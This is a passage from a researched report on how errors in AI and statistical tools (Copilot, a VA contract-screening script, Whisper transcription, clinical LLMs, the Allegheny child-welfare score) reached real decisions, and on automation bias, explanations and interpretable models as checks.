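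A list of Maccabi's past fixtures would have shown within a minute that the West Ham match never took place, and the police had already reviewed the official Dutch reports that contradicted the claims about Amsterdam. Examining Copilot's internal workings would not have helped anyone here. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, whose job included checking it. The Home Affairs Committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that the staff involved did not at first tell their chiefs they had used it, so the people who signed off the report had no special reason to doubt the sentence about the West Ham match.

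### Veterans' contracts marked "munchable"

Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) deliberately used a language model on a large scale. In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. On 17 March, Sahil Lavingia joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. He was a software engineer with no experience of government or health care. By his second day he had written a tool to find VA contracts to cancel, which he labelled "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged.

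For each contract, the tool prompted a language model to extract details such as the total value, then prompted it again to decide whether the contract was "munchable". Both times, the model received only the contract's first 10,000 characters, which ProPublica puts at about 2,500 words. Newer models could have taken more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract.

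The instructions were to spare work "directly supporting patient care" and to flag services that VA staff could easily do themselves. They included no information about how a hospital works or which contracts the law requires. The model flagged internet connections for VA offices as "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. Its output for the lift contract marked every detail "not found" but still gave a reason for cancelling. With no evidence of direct care, the model classified the contract as support services by default.

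Lavingia and his colleagues had revised the instructions after looking at earlier results, but ProPublica found that every clarification dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than with stopping it from flagging too many.

The contract values were also often badly wrong. The model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It misread some values rather than inventing them, because it picked an irrelevant number from the page or received an old version of the contract. The correct values were in a public database, and anyone who sorted the list by price should have noticed the same figure beside about 1,100 different contracts.

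The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said that he passed the list to VA employees, that staff later corrected the errors, and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". A VA spokesman said the department cancelled contracts only after several reviews by its own experts and senior staff. Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, wrote in a letter quoted by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee that contracts directly supporting veterans "were not canceled".

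Some staff told ProPublica they had been given only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their response to 255 characters. But these complaints are about reviews before Lavingia arrived, so they cannot show how carefully anyone checked his list. Many employees could not tell who made the final decisions.

ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The VA says it has 76,000 contracts and has cancelled nearly 600. If officials had chosen those 600 at random, they would have cancelled about 16 of the 2,000 flagged contracts. Two dozen is not many more, though ProPublica could have missed some, since the VA had not released a reliable list. The case therefore stays at the second grade, because ProPublica documented errors in a tool that officials were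 using but did not show that a particular error led to a cancellation.

Reading the instructions exposed most of the faults, with no need to understand the model's internal calculations. Lavingia had published a version of the instructions online in late March. Checking the public database would have corrected the values. But nobody can look up whether a hospital can do without a contract. Judging that would have required somebody who knew the hospital to read the whole contract and have enough time to object.

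### Sentences nobody spoke

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, turns recorded speech into text. It too writes one piece at a time, using the sound and the words it has already produced. During a pause the sound offers little guidance, so the model may add words that are likely to follow the earlier text. Researchers are not certain that this causes the invented text, but *Calm-Whisper* (2025) also argues that writing piece by piece makes the problem worse. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* adds that systems of this type go straight from sound to letters, without a separate dictionary to constrain them.

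In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested the model on 13,140 short recordings from research interviews, some with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They used it to transcribe every recording twice, in April and May 2023. Invented passages usually changed between runs, while real speech came out much the same, so the researchers checked by hand the places where the two transcripts differed.

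Whisper was confirmed to have invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added instructions about softened butter and a mixing bowl. About 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence or a false illness. Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia, who pause more. The true rate may be higher, because the method compares two transcriptions of each recording and misses any invention that is the same in both.

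An error rate of 1.4% per recording can still produce errors in most long conversations. A 15-minute consultation contains 90 ten-second pieces. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.986⁹⁰, or about 72%. This may be why a University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*).

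The 72% figure is not an estimate for hospitals. Burke and Schellmann found that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a tool from Nabla, a company that had adapted Whisper to medical language, and this tool's error rate could be quite different. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla said it was working on the problem and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

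Nabla's tool erased the recording, so nobody could later check a note against what was said. A doctor who approves a note straight after the visit may notice a drug that does not exist, such as the "hyperactivated antibiotics" in one Whisper transcript. She is less likely to notice an extra symptom that fits the patient's illness.

Research since 2024 has produced remedies, but newer versions of Whisper still invent text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) still describes Whisper as the system people run, and warns that developers train other models on its transcripts, which could pass the fault on. That is not inevitable, since *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper, a model trained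 this way, invents less text than the original on long recordings.

*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, reports that four other, unrelated speech models also wrote text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise. All these tests used audio without speech, so their percentages cannot be compared with Koenecke's 1.4%.

Looking inside the model helps with this fault, unlike the others in this section. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) recorded the numbers that Whisper calculates from the sound before it writes anything. They used a second network to split these numbers into separate features, a small group of which distinguished the recordings that led Whisper to invent text. Adjusting those features cut the rate of invented text on non-speech recordings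 from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of over 80% by a different method. A warning based on such features could direct a doctor to a doubtful passage, but she would still need the recording to check it.

The evidence about hospitals remains at the first grade because the errors were measured in research recordings and test clips, not in patients' notes. Burke and Schellmann do not describe any patient who was treated on the basis of an invented sentence. They point out that the effect on patients is hard to discover because consultations are confidential.

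### False advice in a discharge note

If a false statement gets into a patient's record, a second language model may repeat it when a doctor asks for a summary or advice. A February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested how readily models accept such statements. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) and several other accounts say it covered 20 models. Pennic's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) reports nine models and over a million prompts, whereas HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports 3.4 million prompts.

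According to HealthExec, the researchers took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. They also used false claims from social media and 300 invented cases that doctors had checked. Each prompt came in a neutral version and in ten others that supported the claim with a faulty argument, such as circular reasoning. They recorded whether the model accepted the claim.

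The models accepted false statements in discharge notes more often than those in social media posts. Most of the faulty arguments made them less likely to accept a claim, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to. This suggests that the models responded to a claim's wording as well as its medical content. Doctors would want them to be careful with realistic hospital notes. The study belongs at the first grade because it tested prepared prompts and no patient's care depended on the answers.

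In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior researchers, calls for safeguards that check medical claims before a system presents them as fact. Such a check could catch a recommendation that contradicts a treatment guideline, but not an invented allergy or a symptom the patient never mentioned, because no guideline records what one patient said. To find those errors, the doctor would have to ask the patient again or listen to the recording.

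## Why people followed wrong predictions

A doctor can catch an invented symptom in a note by listening to the recording, but she will listen only if she has a reason to doubt the note. Many people who acted on wrong outputs in earlier cases could also have found the error. The Fargo detective could have asked for Angela Lipps's bank records, and VA officials could have looked up what a contract was worth. Researchers have studied why people follow wrong outputs they could check, mostly by giving doctors advice that the researchers knew to be wrong.

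### From a wrong output to a wrong decision

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, leads to two kinds of error. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call them errors of commission and omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she orders a biopsy because software marked a harmless shadow, and an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing.

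An eye-tracking experiment measured errors of omission in ten British breast-screening readers, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers also looked at these cancers for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The experiment shows how these errors happen, but it does not show how often they happen in clinics, because the researchers chose cases with far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

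Anchoring, a pull towards the first number or answer a person sees, can mislead someone who only partly trusts a model. Suppose a doctor would estimate a patient's risk at 20% from the notes, but the model predicts 80%. If she gives the model's estimate a quarter of the weight, her own becomes 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%, which may be enough to change the treatment. Making people decide before they see the advice should weaken this pull. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found that it did in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, though teachers' decisions may be a poor guide to doctors'.

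Time pressure makes both problems worse, because accepting an output takes a second, while checking it may take an hour. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies that link time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

Many workplaces also require staff to justify departing from a model's output but not following it. Insurance staff who worked with nH Predict could reportedly be fired if patients' stays strayed from the forecast. Sánchez points out, however, that a doctor might be legally liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

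Little of this is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

### Radiologists given wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. For each image, they chose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system suggested the correct category for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

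| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests for a healthy woman.

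Diagnostic Imaging, a trade news site, reports that the researchers acknowledged that nobody had read the images without the system. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists came from wrong advice. If they would have got 60% right alone, for example, good suggestions raised their score by about 20 points and bad ones lowered it by about 40. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a real product, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

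A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the false marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each figure comes from just 30 readings, which is too few to conclude that experts are immune, especially given Dratsch's results.

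Clinicians who revise a rating after seeing an AI's assessment are not always deferring to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had made such revisions. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, trust in the AI was the main reason.

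Wrong advice did much less damage in a randomised trial of a more accurate system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 observations of pathologists diagnosing lung samples. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those (about 10% of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all observations) the pathologist became less accurate by adopting its mistake. A product that was wrong ten times as often would do at least ten times as much damage if users followed it at the same rate.

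### Language-model advice with planted errors

The mammogram readers had no special training in the weaknesses of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

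Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors. About 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

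The average probably understates the effect of a single bad recommendation, because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If both groups did equally well on those three, the whole 14-point difference came from the other three, where it would have been 28 points. The training may still have helped. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, and such a group might have done worse.

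### When people ignore good advice

People can also lose accuracy by trusting a machine too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and limited the others to conventional resources. According to Sánchez, the 50 doctors' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Copying its answers would have put a doctor ahead of most colleagues in this trial but would have been dangerous in the Pakistani trial.

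Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors had asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation. Later trials were more encouraging. In one from 2025, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In another, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But doctors and AI together still did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

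Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the reluctance to use a machine's advice after seeing it make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that research on automation bias mostly concerns tasks with a checkable answer, such as reading a scan, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. The kind of task may partly explain why people rely too much on machines in one set of studies and too little in the other, because even a good forecast will often be wrong.

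People's stated trust in a tool is a poor predictor of which error they will make. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mainly of nurses, participants said they trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, yet accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind.

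A study of doctors' use of AI therefore needs to measure both errors:

adoption = wrong answers corrected ÷ cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI right

resistance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources, and could change their own. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, they resisted its answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). An ideal user would score 100% on both measures. The doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because CORA was right much more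 often than it was wrong. Answering alone first should have limited anchoring, but doctors still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA disagreed.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study wrong predictions in real decisions. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given workers a risk score for most calls.

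The tool uses two models trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. For each child, one predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home and the other whether somebody will report the family again. Both outcomes are proxies for danger to the child, since the first is an official's decision and the second depends on whether anyone calls. The models use records of past welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health for everyone connected with the report. The tool converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

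For more than a year, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero. Suppose a mother has four earlier reports on file, and the correct removal score for her son is 19. If the query for those reports returns zero, the tool might show 13 and no mandatory label. The worker could still open the mother's file and see all four reports. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were more than 12 points too low.

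De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the county began using the tool. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

Workers did not ignore the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports before and after its introduction, probably because it had the staff for no more. But among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Workers also departed from the tool often, and more often when it was wrong:

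| Score or label on the screen | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | All cases | 66% |
| Mandatory | Too low for the mandatory label | 57% |
| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

Families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed. The investigators' findings suggest the workers were right to act. When the screen showed 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15% of other families with scores in that range.

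Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with these scores about as often as other families with the same displayed score. Even at the top, they investigated 57% of families who should not have had the mandatory label. The fault probably led to unnecessary investigations of some of these families, but others would have been investigated anyway, so the case stays at the second evidence grade. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool had widened differences in investigation rates by race or neighbourhood poverty.

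The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. If they judged each family mainly from the call and the files, and gave the score on the screen limited weight, their decisions would follow the correct score more closely than the faulty one, because the correct score summarised the same files. The fault also made this easier than usual, because it left facts out of the score that workers could still see elsewhere. If the files had been wrong, the workers would have read the same errors that went into the score.

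Doctors in laboratory experiments are in a weaker position to spot wrong advice than the hotline workers were. They get a short description or a single image, and the researchers may have designed the wrong advice to fit it. The hotline workers had the caller's account and hundreds of pieces of data, and they had done the job before the tool existed. They also had to decide whether a family needed an investigation, and the score estimated only part of the answer. They knew a child might suffer if they were wrong. No researcher could ethically show workers false scores about real children, so there is no randomised version of this study.

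### What explanations did

The Allegheny tool showed workers a number without explaining it. Many proposals for safer AI would add explanations, on the theory that people who can see why a model reached its answer will notice when the reason is bad.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants judged whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They first diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73% of the time. They then saw six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

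| AI model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Michigan Medicine) that its heat maps revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density. But the heat maps reduced the damage by only about 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have provided a useful benefit, made no difference, or done a little extra harm.

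Here the explanation correctly revealed the flaw, but people did not make proper use of it. To use the heat map, a clinician had to realise that the highlighted area showed bone density, that low density is a sign of age, and that age alone should not settle the diagnosis. A written warning that the model was relying on age might have worked better, but the study did not test one.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel out the benefit of AI. If a share *b* of predictions comes from the biased model without heat maps, the average change in accuracy is 2.9 × (1 − *b*) − 11.3 × *b*. This is zero when *b* is about 0.20, so in a hospital where the same effects held, clinicians would be more accurate without AI if more than about one in five predictions had this kind of bias.

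Other studies of AI explanations are also discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the last increase was too small to distinguish from chance. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

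Showing uncertainty had a clearer effect in a second trial of doctors trained in AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

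Doctors can see from a traffic light which recommendation to check, but with a heat map they have to work out for themselves whether anything is wrong. The trial combined the two cues, so we can't tell from it which one helped. The traffic-light rating would also fail if the other three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, which is likely if all four learned it from the same outdated source. A green light on a wrong recommendation could then make doctors less careful.

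Chanda and colleagues found that kind of false reassurance with citations. Their doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer.

| | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 92.0% | 34.8% |

Doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the wrong advice. The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Questions on which a textbook seems to support the wrong answer may be harder. But the result makes sense, because the same system that gave the advice, CORA, had also chosen the sources, and a doctor who read only those would not see the evidence on the other side.

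The hotline workers' files did not depend on the tool's faulty copy of the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs behind each score might have helped workers notice the false zeros, but they warn that workers might have trusted the display and stopped opening the files.

### What let people catch errors

People in these studies were best protected from wrong predictions when they could examine the evidence themselves and had the skill to interpret it. That skill may fade. Sánchez describes 19 experienced doctors in Poland who searched for precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised and covered only the three months before and after the introduction, so other changes may explain the fall. But it gives Allegheny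 County a reason to check whether workers who have never done the job without a score are as good at departing from it as those who have.

The evidence about time is weaker because none of these trials gave some doctors longer than others. The Pakistani doctors all had 12 and a half minutes per case. Still, people cannot use files that they don't have time to open before the next call.

Staff need the authority to override a prediction because an error they notice but cannot correct still affects the person concerned, as Australia's aged-care assessors found. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" investigation, but they still declined about a third of them. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on healthcare safety, cites work arguing that having a clinician present is not enough unless the clinician has knowledge, room to think, authority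 and a real chance to intervene.

But people can misuse their authority to override predictions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also describe human errors in Maryland's recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

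Feedback on outcomes can make a wrong tool look right, even though it should help people learn when to trust a tool. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026) asked 105 doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each result immediately.

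The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only about 14 of the other 30, so the labels would seem to be right. The difference came entirely from the doctors' decisions to treat more of the first group. To see this, they had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups, but most did not. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

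In a second experiment with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect: 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. Vinas and colleagues caution that deferring to an AI label may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about a disease. In practice, doctors can also consult medical histories and guidelines.

Feedback can expose an error only if someone collects outcomes both for people who received an intervention and for similar people who did not, and compares them. Hospitals and agencies seldom do this. A hotline worker who sends an investigator to a home may learn what the investigator found, but if she sends nobody, she may hear about the child again only when another call comes in.

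## Which checks would have exposed each error

An agency that collects outcomes may eventually find a fault in its model, but by then some people will have suffered from it. Earlier checks are possible, and they draw on four kinds of knowledge:

- what the label and the data are, including who recorded the outcome and whom the records leave out
- how the model computes a score from a person's features
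- how well it performs on new people and on each group of them
- what happens once staff use it

One kind of knowledge about a model does not guarantee another. Amsterdam's developers could see how every input changed a welfare applicant's score, but not whether the past investigations were a sound basis for it. Obermeyer's team found the fault in the cost-based care score from its label and results, without the formula. People who say such failures prove a need to understand models usually mean knowing how the model computes.

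### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that an interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one. On tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, she finds that neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods on a fixed set of data varied by at most 1%. The team gained much more by using the results to find and correct mistakes in the data, then training again.

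Rudin also argues that a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a black box, can never match the model completely. If it did, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and a defendant cannot tell which group he is in. Even when an explanation matches the model's output, it may rely on different factors. It could reproduce a model's scores by using race, for example, when the model uses only age and criminal history, because the three are correlated. Heat maps can also look almost the same for very different labels, as Rudin shows with two maps of one photograph, one marking a network's evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

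An interpretable model is also easier to correct. One of Rudin's examples is a score sheet for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It adds one point each for two or more earlier arrests, for five or more, for an earlier arrest under a local ordinance, and for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old man with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, a predicted risk of 73.1%. If one of those arrests was of someone else with his name, he can show that his score should be 1 and his risk 50%. Glenn Rodríguez had to compare forms with other prisoners to learn anything similar about COMPAS. But the sheet doesn't show whether police arrest people in the man's neighbourhood more readily than elsewhere.

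Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that a company will struggle to charge for a formula that fits on a card. She suggests a rule against black boxes for high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

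### Tested reliability or understandable reasons

The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments nobody can explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before answering it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. London thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is assurance of some offsetting benefit. He adds that a plausible explanation can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

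London's argument is strong when somebody has tested a model the way people will use it. A drug trial compares patients who get the drug with patients who do not. Few of the models in the documented cases had passed a comparable test before staff used them, and accuracy on old records is a poor substitute. The pneumonia network's asthma pattern would have let it pass a test on old records, because asthma patients in those records did die less often.

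In 2021 the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, whose team found the chest drains, called current explanation methods a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. She thinks explanations should help people audit and monitor systems, according to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute page about one of her talks. The evidence fits this distinction. DeGrave's team could follow up a suspicious heat map by swapping the side markers on X-rays and running the model again. A doctor on a ward has one map and a few minutes, and heat maps did little to protect the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment from a biased model. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations against such criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

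Hatherley and colleagues share the doubts about post hoc explanations but reject London's conclusion. They point out that a diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and experts are more inclined to reject advice from a system they cannot understand. Invented figures show how this reluctance could outweigh a black box's greater accuracy. Suppose doctors alone are right 75% of the time. A black box is right 90% of the time, but they follow it in only half of cases, whether or not it is right. They will be right in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5% of cases. If they instead have an interpretable model that is right 86% of the time, and follow it in four cases out of five, they will be right in 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 75% = 83.8%.

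This shows only that an interpretable model could do more good, which is all Hatherley and colleagues claim. The result depends on how often doctors follow each model and whether they can tell its good advice from bad. Some explanations have also made doctors more willing to accept wrong answers. Patients may also agree with London. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

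### Newer evidence on accuracy and explanations

Recent results on structured data mostly support Rudin's claim about accuracy. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained four kinds of model on the records of stroke patients and tested them on patients from later months. Logistic regression and an explainable boosting machine, the kind of model Amsterdam used, both had an AUROC of 0.794. Boosted decision trees reached 0.792 and neural networks 0.789 to 0.791, so the extra complexity of these two opaque kinds did not improve their predictions.

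Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, tried to open up one of the newest kinds of black box. A tabular foundation model is a large network that can make predictions from a new table of records without fresh training. They replaced its last step with a weighted average of the labels *y* in that table:

prediction = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + *w*₃*y*₃ + …

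With the altered model, a doctor could see, for instance, that a predicted risk of 30% came mainly from ten earlier patients, three of whom had died. The model performed as well as existing ones on 55 data sets. But the network still chooses the weights, and the doctor cannot follow how it decides which patients are alike. If the label were cost, the prediction would be an average of past costs.

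*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce the shortest models took much longer to train. All these results come from tabular data, so they don't show that a readable model could replace a network that interprets X-rays. Even on tabular data, the 1990s neural network beat logistic regression by 0.09 on one set of pneumonia patients.

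Liu and Yang also measured how closely an explanation can fit a model. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, write a formula to imitate each stroke model. On average these formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, far better than Rudin's worry about explanations might suggest. But half of them had 128 terms or more, too many for a doctor to take in. An analyst fitted a simpler formula of 42 terms, which reproduced 95.9%.

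The fit was worst for the neural networks, where the formula's score differed from the model's by an average of 0.27 on the log-odds scale. A gap of that size would turn a risk of 20% into 16% or 25%. Giving the language model the networks' internal numbers raised the share of variation it reproduced only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

### A blinded audit through queries alone

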